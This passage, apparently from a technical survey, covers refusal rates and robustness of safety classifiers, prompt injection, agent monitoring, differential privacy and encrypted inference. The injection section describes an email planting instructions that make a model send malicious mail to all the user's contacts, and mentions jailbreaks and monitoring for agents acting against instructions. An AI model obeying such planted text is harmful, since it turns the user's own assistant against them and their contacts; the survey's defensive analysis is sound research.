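In the newer comparison, the final system refused 0.05% of traffic and the old design refused 0.073%, a drop of about a third. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it starts from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, but all these rates are very low. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges for a second check, and the system would have refused about 50.

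The average refusal rate can also hide differences between users. When the researchers set the probe and the separate classifiers to refuse the same share of general conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Chemists and biologists may therefore see far more than one refusal in 2,000. The figures cover only one narrow domain, and a developer who also screens for fraud, self-harm and hacking would probably refuse more.

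The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but thin. If the final system were as easy to break as the first, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The four systems also guarded different chatbots, and the prizes and questions changed between tests. Anthropic adds that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation, though nobody has yet found one for the final system.

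### Does longer reasoning help?

A screening model can also write out its reasoning before it decides. This may help it apply a written policy to an unfamiliar case, but every additional sentence takes time and computation. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a computer chip for faster screening, describes how OpenAI limits both. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner examines only what smaller, faster classifiers select, and it sometimes runs alongside the chatbot so that users don't have to wait.

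Both measures reduce the possible benefit of longer reasoning. Suppose the small classifiers send 95% of attacks to the reasoning model, which blocks 99% of them. The system then blocks about 94% of all attacks, and even perfect reasoning would raise this only to 95%. If the reasoning model runs alongside the chatbot, the user may also see part of a harmful answer before the system stops it.

Reasoning might also help the chatbot itself notice that a request is a disguised version of a forbidden one. It helps less if the model's rules for borderline cases are wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence the reasoning too. OpenAI's arrangement shows that reasoning takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't show that more reasoning makes a model more robust. To test that, a developer would have to run the same model at several reasoning lengths, adapt the attacks to each, and measure over-refusals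 and delays as well as successful attacks. Comparing a reasoning model with an older model wouldn't be enough, because their training differs in many other ways.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An indirect prompt injection targets the user, who was the attacker in the attacks described so far. The attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them when it reads the text for the user. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* gives an example from the 2025 NIST taxonomy, in which a model reads an email containing instructions to send malicious emails to all of the user's contacts.

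Models are vulnerable to commands planted in a document because the document and the user's request reach them as a single stream of text. A developer can mark where the document begins and train the model to complete the user's task even when the document contains such commands. This is another form of adversarial training on prompts, but here over-refusal means ignoring instructions that the user wants the model to follow. A model that ignores every instruction in a document is safe from planted commands, but it can't follow a recipe or install software from a manual. The model has to learn whose instructions to follow, which often can't be determined from the wording alone.

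Screening documents with a classifier also disrupts agents more often, because they read so many documents. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless document in 1,000. A person who asks about a single document will rarely notice, but an agent that reads 200 documents per task would encounter at least one false alarm in about 18% of tasks.

Operators can also limit the damage when an injection succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that protection against prompt injection still needs work. It recommends established security measures, including running agents in isolated environments, giving them only the access they need, and monitoring them for unusual behaviour. These limits can still work when the model follows the attacker's instructions. An email assistant without permission to send messages can't spread a malicious one, but it also can't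 reply to a colleague.

Government guidance is moving in the same direction. A US request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists indirect prompt injection among several risks of putting a model inside an agent. Another is harmful behaviour by models that nobody has attacked, which training against injected commands would not prevent. The November 2026 draft by Vassilev and colleagues covers ways to reduce and manage the consequences of attacks.

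Monitoring also takes computation. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all public use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, and acknowledges that this takes a significant amount of computation. Unlike refusals, monitoring affects every task in which the agent uses a tool, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

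## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost?

The defences discussed so far protect a model's answers, but a model can also expose personal data from its training set. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites attacks that extracted training text from a large language model and reconstructed training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

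Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness to training, so that no single record can change the likely result by much. A training method M is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε_DP) · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. The privacy budget ε_DP limits how much one record can multiply the probability of a result. The small allowance δ covers rare exceptions, and researchers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

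### What does a privacy budget guarantee?

Suppose an attacker suspects that a certain person's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the finished model can raise the attacker's confidence only this far:

| ε_DP | Largest change in odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

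A privacy budget of 1 is a strong guarantee. A budget of 8, the most common in image research, would allow an attacker to become almost certain whether a particular record was in the training data. But this is a worst-case limit, which holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything else about the data. Real attackers usually learn much less.

Two properties make the definition practical. Nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. If a developer trains several models on the same data, the budgets add up, so two models with a budget of 1 each have a combined budget of at most 2.

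### Clipping and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues introduced for deep networks in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of about B examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shortening any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
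4. Average the clipped gradients, add random noise, and update the parameters.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

De and colleagues write the update as

w ← w − η · [(1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) · ξ],

where w stands for the parameters, η for the step size, gᵢ for the gradient of example i, and ξ for a list of independent random values from a standard normal distribution. The noise level σ is the developer's choice. Clipping limits what any one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

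Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and a batch contains two images with gradients (3, 4) and (−0.6, 0). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.6, so it stays the same. The average gradient was (1.2, 2) before clipping and is (0, 0.4) afterwards, so it no longer changes the first parameter. Raising C would reduce this distortion, but the noise grows in proportion to C.

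Larger batches reduce the noise in the averaged gradient because the noise is added once per batch and then divided by the batch size, B. The length of the remaining noise is about σC√d/B, where d is the number of parameters. For a network with 8.9 million parameters, with σ and C both equal to 1, that length is about 11.7 for a batch of 256 and 0.18 for a batch of 16,384. The averaged gradient can't be longer than 1, so with the smaller batch the noise is more than 11 times as long as the gradient.

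However, a larger batch uses more of the privacy budget at each step because each example is more likely to be in it. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* reports an experiment that increased the batch size from 1,024 to 65,536 while keeping the number of updates constant. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, and ε_DP fell from 980 million to 67,000. Even 67,000 is too high for a useful privacy guarantee, and the run with the largest batch needed 64 times as many passes through the data as the run with the smallest.

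According to *DiSK* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024), the noise required in the averaged gradient for a given privacy budget grows with the square root of the number of updates and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Halving ε_DP doubles the noise, and doubling the dataset cancels that increase. Small datasets are therefore the hardest to train on privately.

### CIFAR-10 without other photographs

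De and colleagues list Abadi and colleagues' 2016 CIFAR-10 result among those that used pretraining on other images, so it isn't comparable with results from models trained from scratch. Early in 2022, the best published accuracy for a model trained from scratch was 71.7%, at a privacy budget of 7.5. De and colleagues reached 81.4% at a budget of 8 with WideResNet-40-4, which reaches more than 95% with standard training.

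Most of their gain came from better training settings. The table shows accuracy on images held out from the training set as they added changes one at a time, always with a privacy budget of 8.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Standardised weights | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
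| Averaging the parameters over time | 79.7% |

Group normalisation rescales the signals within each image. The more common batch normalisation mixes information between images, so clipping one image's gradient would no longer limit that image's influence. The altered copies are cropped or flipped versions of an image. De and colleagues average the gradients of each image's copies before clipping, so the copies together count as one image and do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

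Results for a smaller network, WideResNet-16-4, separate the effect of the noise from that of the other changes to training. The network's accuracy exceeds 94% after standard training. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) reports 88.9% with clipping but no noise. Adding enough noise for a privacy budget of 8 lowers accuracy to 79.5%, and a budget of 1 lowers it to 56.8%. Clipping and the other changes to training therefore reduce accuracy by about 5 points at any budget, while the noise reduces it by a further 9 points at a budget of 8 and 32 at a budget of 1.

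Later researchers have mainly improved results at small privacy budgets. In *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2023) used a network whose filters recognise a pattern in several rotations and reflections, so it doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. It has 256,000 parameters, 35 times fewer than WideResNet-40-4, which makes the noise vector about six times shorter. Training took about 6 hours on one processor, versus 70 for their rerun of the larger network at a budget of 8.

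Tang and colleagues first trained a network on computer-generated patterns, using no photographs or personal data. They then used a small part of the privacy budget to train the final layer on CIFAR-10 and the rest to train the whole network.

| Method | ε_DP = 1 | ε_DP = 2 | ε_DP = 4 | ε_DP = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, WideResNet-40-4 | 56.4% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Hölzl and colleagues | – | 71.8% | – | 81.6% |
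| Tang and colleagues | 72.3% | – | 81.9% | – |

At a privacy budget of 8, Tang and colleagues' network is about 6 points less accurate than the same network trained without noise. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) still treat Tang and colleagues' method as the best for CIFAR-10 without public photographs. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) presents a new way of updating the parameters, but the accuracy it reports at a budget of 8 is only roughly equal to that of DP-SGD.

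The best private models trained from scratch lose more clean accuracy than the best adversarially trained ones, and the loss is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100 at a privacy budget of 8, Tang and colleagues reached 55.0%, compared with 71.7% without noise. On ImageNet, De and colleagues reached 32.4% with a network that matches a standard ResNet-50, which scores about 77% without noise. Zhang, Bu and colleagues reached 36.9% by combining each noisy gradient with a prediction based on earlier ones. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) cites a model that reached 39.2%.

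Two details can make such results look better than they are. De and colleagues tried many settings on the private data and, as they acknowledge, did not count the privacy lost in that search. Some methods also protect only part of the data. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at a privacy budget of 1, which would be a major advance, but its guarantee covers only the images, not the labels. A label such as a diagnosis may be what patients most want to keep secret.

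### Does pretraining on public data remove the loss?

A developer can train a model on public images without differential privacy, then fine-tune it on the private images with DP-SGD. The model already recognises shapes and textures, so it has less to learn from noisy updates. De and colleagues found that this pretraining removes most of the accuracy loss on the usual benchmarks.

| Private dataset | Pretraining | ε_DP = 1 | ε_DP = 8 | Without privacy |
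|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8% | 81.4% | more than 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% | – |
| ImageNet | None | – | 32.4% | about 77% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

JFT-4B is an internal Google collection of four billion labelled images. For a network pretrained on it, fine-tuning with differential privacy gives ImageNet accuracy 1.8 points lower than fine-tuning without privacy at a privacy budget of 8, and 4.1 points lower at a budget of 1.

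The guarantee covers only the images used for fine-tuning. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini argue that this can mislead people, because a photograph that anyone can download may still be personal, and a pretrained model can leak it. *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners, says that the line between public and private data is blurred and that the context in which information appears matters. A person who posted a family photograph for friends might object to a company calling it public, even if the company broke no rule.

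The same three researchers also question whether the benchmarks are realistic. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain everyday objects, so pretraining on one prepares a model unusually well for the other. Medical images are a better test because they are sensitive and look quite different from web photographs. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore tested private training on EyePACS, a collection of retina photographs used to grade diabetic eye disease. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), where guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

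| Model | ε_DP = 1 | ε_DP = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on fixed image filters, no pretraining | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pretraining clearly helps here too, but a privacy budget of 1 still lowers the pretrained network's score by 14 points. The best non-private AUC that Mokhtari and colleagues cite is 95.1%, so the pretrained network would be far behind even without noise.

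Larger batches and altered copies of the training images, which help on CIFAR-10, also improved most results on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They generally did not help on EyePACS, a collection of retina photographs with only 35,126 training images. Many hospitals have even fewer images, and the rule about noise and dataset size suggests they would lose more accuracy.

### A private language model

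Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, applied differential privacy to all of a language model's pretraining. They argue that applying it only during fine-tuning gives a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details from web text. Google has released their billion-parameter model for anyone to download.

The budget is at most 2, with δ around one in ten billion, and the protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Someone whose details appear in many sequences therefore has weaker protection than this budget provides for a single sequence. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources repeated documents fewer than three times. For a sequence that appears seven times, the general rule gives a budget of 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a million.

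To choose the training settings, Sinha and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss before anyone trains it at full size. For each model size and ratio of noise to batch size, they trained at seven learning rates, fitted a parabola to the final losses, and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then trained for five different lengths and fitted

L = E + A / T^α,

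where L is the loss, T is the number of updates, and E, A and α are constants. From these curves they estimated the loss for combinations they had not tried. The prediction for the final model was within 1% of its actual loss.

Private training takes a lot of computation, as their settings show. They ran 100,000 updates on about 518,000 sequences each, or roughly 53 trillion tokens in total. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter mentioned earlier, a billion-parameter model needs only 20 billion, though developers often train small models for much longer than that. Because the batches were so large, the length of the noise in each update was only about 4% of the clipping limit.

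VaultGemma is much less accurate than a recent non-private model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B. Its scores are closer to those of GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
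| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Only part of the gap between the two Gemma models is due to privacy. VaultGemma uses the training data and recipe of the older Gemma 2 series, and Sinha and colleagues did not train a non-private copy with the same settings. The large gap on TriviaQA is still expected, because a fact that appears in only a few passages looks much like a personal detail, and DP-SGD makes both hard to learn.

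*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when it measured the share of correct factual claims in text the models wrote. On topics in artificial intelligence, an average of 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On general science, the averages were 39.5% and 50.4%. VaultGemma did better than GPT-2 on artificial intelligence, where GPT-2 averaged 27.7%, but only about as well on general science.

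In return, VaultGemma seems to memorise very little. Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, while every non-private Gemma model produced some. A cleverer attack could extract information that this test misses, but the formal guarantee also limits how much.

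### Who loses the most accuracy?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that private training reduced accuracy much more for under-represented classes and groups. In one experiment, a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and DP-SGD widened the gap. They found the same effect in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis of text.

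They attribute the effect to clipping and noise. A model makes larger errors on unfamiliar examples, so their gradients tend to be longer, and clipping shortens long gradients the most. Suppose a batch has 95 images from a large group, with gradients of length 0.5, and 5 from a small group, with gradients of length 8. Before clipping, the small group contributes 40 of the total length of 87.5, or 46%. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 reduces its share to 5 of 52.5, or less than 10%. The noise then makes it harder to learn from the small group's remaining contribution.

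*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) aims to keep privacy from lowering accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) describes a measure that Esipova and colleagues proposed for this purpose. For each group, it subtracts the private model's average accuracy from the non-private model's accuracy. A private model is fair if this difference is the same for every group.

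Equal losses don't make a model equally accurate for everyone. If a non-private model is right 95% of the time for one group and 80% for another, and privacy lowers both figures by 5 points, the private model counts as fair by this measure, but the 15-point gap remains. A developer could also equalise the losses by making the model worse for the larger group, without helping either group.

Pretraining reduces the overall loss of accuracy, so it should also reduce the differences in loss between groups. But a small average loss can still mean a large loss for one group, as it can with adversarial training. If privacy lowers average accuracy by 1.8 points and all the additional errors fall on a group that makes up 5% of the data, that group's accuracy falls by 36 points.

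### Are private models harder to attack?

Differential privacy limits the effect of any one training record on the model, so its guarantee doesn't cover evasion attacks. Still, some earlier experiments suggested that private models resist evasion better. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that those experiments used only attacks that follow the gradient, and finds that DP-SGD can hide the gradient as a side effect.

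The paper therefore also transferred adversarial examples from one model to another. Its results suggest that private models may be easier to fool than standard ones, and that robustness decreases as the noise increases, especially with a high clipping limit. Adversarial examples seemed to transfer better between private models than between private and non-private ones, so an attacker could train a private model on similar data and use it to prepare the attack.

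A developer who wants both protections has to add a separate defence against evasion. Randomised smoothing, one such defence, needs only the finished model, so it uses none of the privacy budget. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) also changes private training to prepare the model for smoothing. At a privacy budget of 3, it reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods with the same privacy guarantee.

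The definition of differential privacy implies protection against poisoning, but this protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. Ignoring δ, an attacker who changes k records can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^(k·ε_DP). If an attack would succeed 1% of the time with clean data, then with a privacy budget (ε_DP) of 1, one poisoned record can raise this to at most 2.7% and three to at most 20%. With five, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. With a budget of 8, a single record is enough to push the bound above 100%. To guarantee anything against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, the budget per document would have to be below about 0.018.

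In practice, DP-SGD may block more poisoning than its formal guarantee covers. A backdoor depends on a few unusual examples having a large effect on the model, and clipping reduces that effect, just as it reduces the effect of data from a small group of people. An attacker who knows about the clipping can add more examples that each have a weaker effect, so a fair test has to include such attacks.

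Robustness may in turn make privacy worse. De and colleagues note that a growing gap between training and test accuracy can be a sign that a model leaks more about its training data, and robust overfitting produces such a gap. Lee and colleagues' models withstood attacks on the hardest images only if they had trained on those images. An attacker could therefore attack a model on a particular photograph and guess from the result whether the photograph was in the training data. This would work less well on easier photographs, because a model can get those right without having trained on them.

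A developer can combine adversarial training with DP-SGD by attacking each image separately before computing and clipping its gradient. Each image's influence stays within the same limit, so the privacy guarantee still holds. But the model would probably lose accuracy from both methods, because each makes it harder to learn from unusual images.

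## Does computing on encrypted data lower accuracy?

Encrypting a file or a network connection does not change a model's predictions, because the receiver decrypts the data and recovers the same bits before the model uses them. But whoever runs the model can then read the data. A hospital that sends scans to a cloud service over an encrypted connection still has to trust the service with the scans.

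Homomorphic encryption lets a service calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several servers so that no single server can read them. Both methods often change the model's arithmetic, which can lower accuracy. Trusted hardware runs the original model and decrypts the data only inside a protected part of a computer.

None of these methods defends against evasion attacks. An attacker can encrypt an altered image as easily as an ordinary one, and a faithful encrypted calculation gives the same wrong answer as the original model. Encryption can also interfere with a defence, because a provider can't use an ordinary classifier to screen requests it can't read. These methods also don't limit what someone can learn about the training data from a finished model, whereas differential privacy adds noise for that purpose.

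### Adding and multiplying without decrypting

In homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts numbers with a secret key and sends them to a service. The service adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, and only the client can decrypt the result. If the client encrypts 3 and 5, the service can calculate 2 × 3 + 5 and return an encrypted 11 without learning the 3, the 5 or the 11.

Most recent systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which makes two kinds of small error. The first comes from multiplying each number by a large scaling factor and rounding the result to the nearest whole number. With a factor of 1,000, the number 0.3337 becomes 334. Squaring that gives 111,556, which CKKS divides by 1,000 and rounds to 112, representing 0.112. The true square is about 0.1114. Real scaling factors can exceed a trillion, so this error is usually tiny. The second error is random noise,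 which the scheme needs for security.

An encrypted number can also be multiplied only a limited number of times before the service has to refresh it through a slow operation called bootstrapping, which adds a little more error. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an error of about 0.0001 at a typical bootstrapping step.

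Much of a neural network consists of weighted sums, which need only addition and multiplication. But ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, requires exponentials and division. CKKS doesn't offer comparisons, exponentials or division, so developers replace functions like these with polynomials.

### How a polynomial replaces a ReLU

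For inputs between −4 and 4, the best approximation to the ReLU that uses no power higher than x² is

p(x) = x²/8 + x/2 + 1/4.

| Input x | ReLU | Polynomial | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (outside the range) | 0 | 40.25 | 40.25 |
| −8 (outside) | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 (outside) | 8 | 12.25 | 4.25 |

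The error never exceeds 0.25 inside the fitted range, but it grows quickly outside that range because the x² term dominates. The next layer may then receive a number far larger than any its own polynomial was fitted for, so a single value outside the range can ruin the whole answer. The service can't check for such values directly because it sees only encrypted numbers.

A developer could fit the polynomial to a wider range, but the best polynomial for −16 to 16 has errors of up to 1. Reducing the error again requires higher powers of x. The highest power needed for a given error grows in proportion to the width of the range, according to the standard bound that Fan and colleagues use. For functions with a kink, such as the ReLU, halving the error also doubles that power. Higher powers require more multiplications in a row and therefore more bootstrapping, so a developer can usually recover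 lost accuracy by using more computing time.

### Early results on small images

CryptoNets, introduced in 2016, showed that a small network could classify encrypted images. According to *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2018), the network had four hidden layers and was 99% accurate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One prediction took 205 seconds, but the system processed thousands of images together, so a client with many images could get about 59,000 predictions an hour. The method didn't extend to deep networks because the noise grew with every layer, which required larger encrypted messages.

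*CryptoDL* (2017) trained networks with polynomials in place of the usual activation functions, so the weights could adapt to the approximation. Accuracy on MNIST was 99.52%, compared with 99.77% for the best model without encryption. The polynomials may not account for the whole gap, because the two models may have differed in other ways. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 91.5%, compared with 94.78% for RobustBench's standard model, which is also a different network.

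### Keeping a language model's numbers in range

Large language models produce a few internal values that are far larger than the rest. All the numbers that share a polynomial then need a range wide enough for these outliers. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used two methods to reduce the outliers in Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, without retraining it.

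The first method is to rotate the model's internal vectors, which spreads one large value over many positions. For example, a suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest entry but keeps the vector's length the same. The developer adjusts the neighbouring weights to cancel the rotation, so the model still computes the same function.

The second deals with outliers at the start of a text. The system puts fixed tokens before the user's prompt so that the largest values occur at those tokens. The tokens are public, so the service can process them in advance without encryption.

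Softmax needs a further trick, because exponentials grow so quickly. The system divides the scores by a power of two, computes their softmax, then repeatedly squares and rescales the probabilities until it has undone the division. For example, dividing scores of 4 and 0 by 4 gives 1 and 0, whose softmax probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. Squaring these and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.881 and 0.119. A second round gives 0.982 and 0.018, the correct probabilities for the original scores. The polynomial that approximates the exponential now needs to cover only a small range, but each round requires a division, which the system also has to approximate.

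### How much quality do the approximations cost?

Researchers usually measure the loss of accuracy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fan and colleagues took Llama-3-8B, replaced the functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data with polynomials, and ran the result without encryption. Perplexity rose about 1%, from 12.67 to 12.79, and stayed at 12.79 when they allowed larger errors in the functions that mattered least. The test used only 1,016 tokens, and the paper's entry for the fully encrypted model is still a placeholder, so the additional effect of CKKS noise on perplexity is unknown. Separately, three encrypted runs on one prompt all gave the expected next token.

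*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several approximations on more text. Its system computes mostly in CKKS but passes some steps to a second encryption scheme, which handles one number at a time and can look up a function's value in a table. An earlier system, PEGASUS, did this with a single table of evenly spaced entries. For 1/x between 0.01 and 100, such a table with 2,048 entries uses one value for all inputs from 0.01 to about 0.06, although 1/x falls from 100 to 17 over that range. ROSETTA divides the range of inputs into four segments, places more entries where the function changes fastest, and draws straight lines between them.

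The table shows how much each approach raised perplexity, averaged over five text collections. The last column is for the system in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), which stays in CKKS throughout.

| Model | PEGASUS, one table | ROSETTA, segmented tables | Cachemir, CKKS only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | +30.0% | +1.6% | +1.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | +157.8% | +3.3% | +0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | +10.0% | +0.6% | – |
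| Qwen2-7B | +266.2% | +0.1% | – |

A careful approximation lowers accuracy by a few per cent at most, but a crude one can make a model useless. The damage varies widely between models of similar size, so a developer can't assume that settings for one will suit another. Two systems, NEXUS and MOAI, gave no usable perplexity on LLaMA-3-8B because they fixed a single maximum softmax score in advance and the model's scores exceeded it. The softmax scores spanned less than 64 in most layers, but up to 109 in the last layer. These tests used the approximations without encryption, so they leave out some of the noise that encrypted computation adds.

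### Time and memory under homomorphic encryption

The times below cover reading a prompt but not generating a response. The systems ran on different hardware, so the table shows the scale of the delay, not which system is fastest. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than the Llama models.

| System | Model | Encrypted input | Processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 tokens | 1 A100 | 602 seconds |
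| MOAI | BERT-base | 128 tokens | 1 H200 | 141 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 seconds |

Park and colleagues saved time by encrypting only the end of the prompt, which suits a user asking a private question about a public document but not a user whose document is also private. Fan and colleagues' system needed 58.9 GiB of memory, about four times what the model's weights take up at the usual 16 bits each.

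Writing an answer takes much longer, because the model produces one token at a time. Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds per token, so a 100-token answer would take 55 minutes. ROSETTA took 5 to 7 minutes per token for LLaMA-3-8B on one A100, so the same answer would take about nine hours at its fastest speed. Yu, Soto and colleagues report less than 100 seconds per token for Cachemir on the same model, but it took 8 to 10 minutes when Yu, Ding and colleagues reimplemented it for their comparison. A published time can therefore depend as much on the software and hardware as on the method.

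*SoK*, a review of this field by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), puts the slowdown from computing on encrypted data at roughly 10,000 times. At that rate, a token that normally takes a hundredth of a second would take 100 seconds.

### Splitting a number among three servers

Secure multi-party computation hides a number by splitting it into random-looking shares. Suppose a client wants three servers to add 25 and 40 without learning either number. All sums wrap around at 100, so 140 counts as 40. For each number, the client chooses two shares at random and sets the third so the three add up to that number.

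| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 25 | 61 | 88 | 76 | 25 |
| Shares of 40 | 13 | 52 | 75 | 40 |
| Each server's sum | 74 | 40 | 51 | 65 |

Each server adds its own two shares, and the client adds the three results to get 65. Two servers working together learn nothing about the original numbers, but all three could reconstruct them, so the client has to trust that at least one server won't collude with the others. The same method lets a server total many participants' model updates without seeing any individual update, as the next section describes.

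Multiplying two secret numbers x and y requires the servers to communicate. In advance, they receive shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. They then reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random to anyone who doesn't know a and b, and use the identity

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

If x = 6, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 3, then c = 6 and both differences are 4, so the formula gives 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42. Each server can calculate its share of this total on its own.

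None of these steps loses accuracy when the numbers are whole. But models use fractions, which the servers store as scaled whole numbers with some rounding. The servers can also compute a ReLU exactly by running a protocol that compares a secret number with zero, but this takes several rounds of messages. Many systems avoid some of these rounds by using polynomials instead, which lowers accuracy for the same reason as in homomorphic encryption.

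The number of rounds matters because each round has to wait for the network. In a calculation with 1,000 rounds, the waiting alone takes 50 seconds between distant servers with a 50-millisecond delay, but only 0.2 seconds between neighbouring servers with a 0.2-millisecond delay. *PUMA* (2023) reported secure inference with LLaMA-7B in five minutes. Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums and secret shares for the other functions. One hybrid, *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), reduced communication by a factor of 1.4 to 30.4 compared with earlier hybrids and kept accuracy close to that of the unencrypted model on selected GLUE tasks.

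### Approximation or a smaller model?

Because these methods are slow, developers are tempted to use a smaller model, which can lower accuracy much more than the approximations do. In the ROSETTA tests, GPT-2 Base took 1.3 minutes per token, a quarter of the 5.2 minutes LLaMA-3-8B took. But even the largest GPT-2 scored 20 points below Gemma 3 1B on the school science test in the previous section. GPT-2 makes the same mistakes without encryption, but a user who chooses it to make encrypted computation faster still loses that accuracy.

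*SecureRouter* (2026) tries to limit this loss by choosing a model for each encrypted input, so that easy inputs can go to a small model and hard ones to a larger one. The smallest model, BERT-tiny, has only 4.4 million parameters. *SecMoE* (2026) notes that most earlier work tested basic models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller than the models used in practice.

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems that use homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation or both. Forty approximated some of the model's functions, 14 changed the model's design, and seven kept its calculations exact. The largest model in these systems had 13 billion parameters, while production models have hundreds of billions or more. Das, Azad and Saxena project that a model with 70 billion parameters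 would need minutes to hours of computation per token and terabytes of communication for the initial setup. Each terabyte takes more than two hours to send at one gigabit per second.

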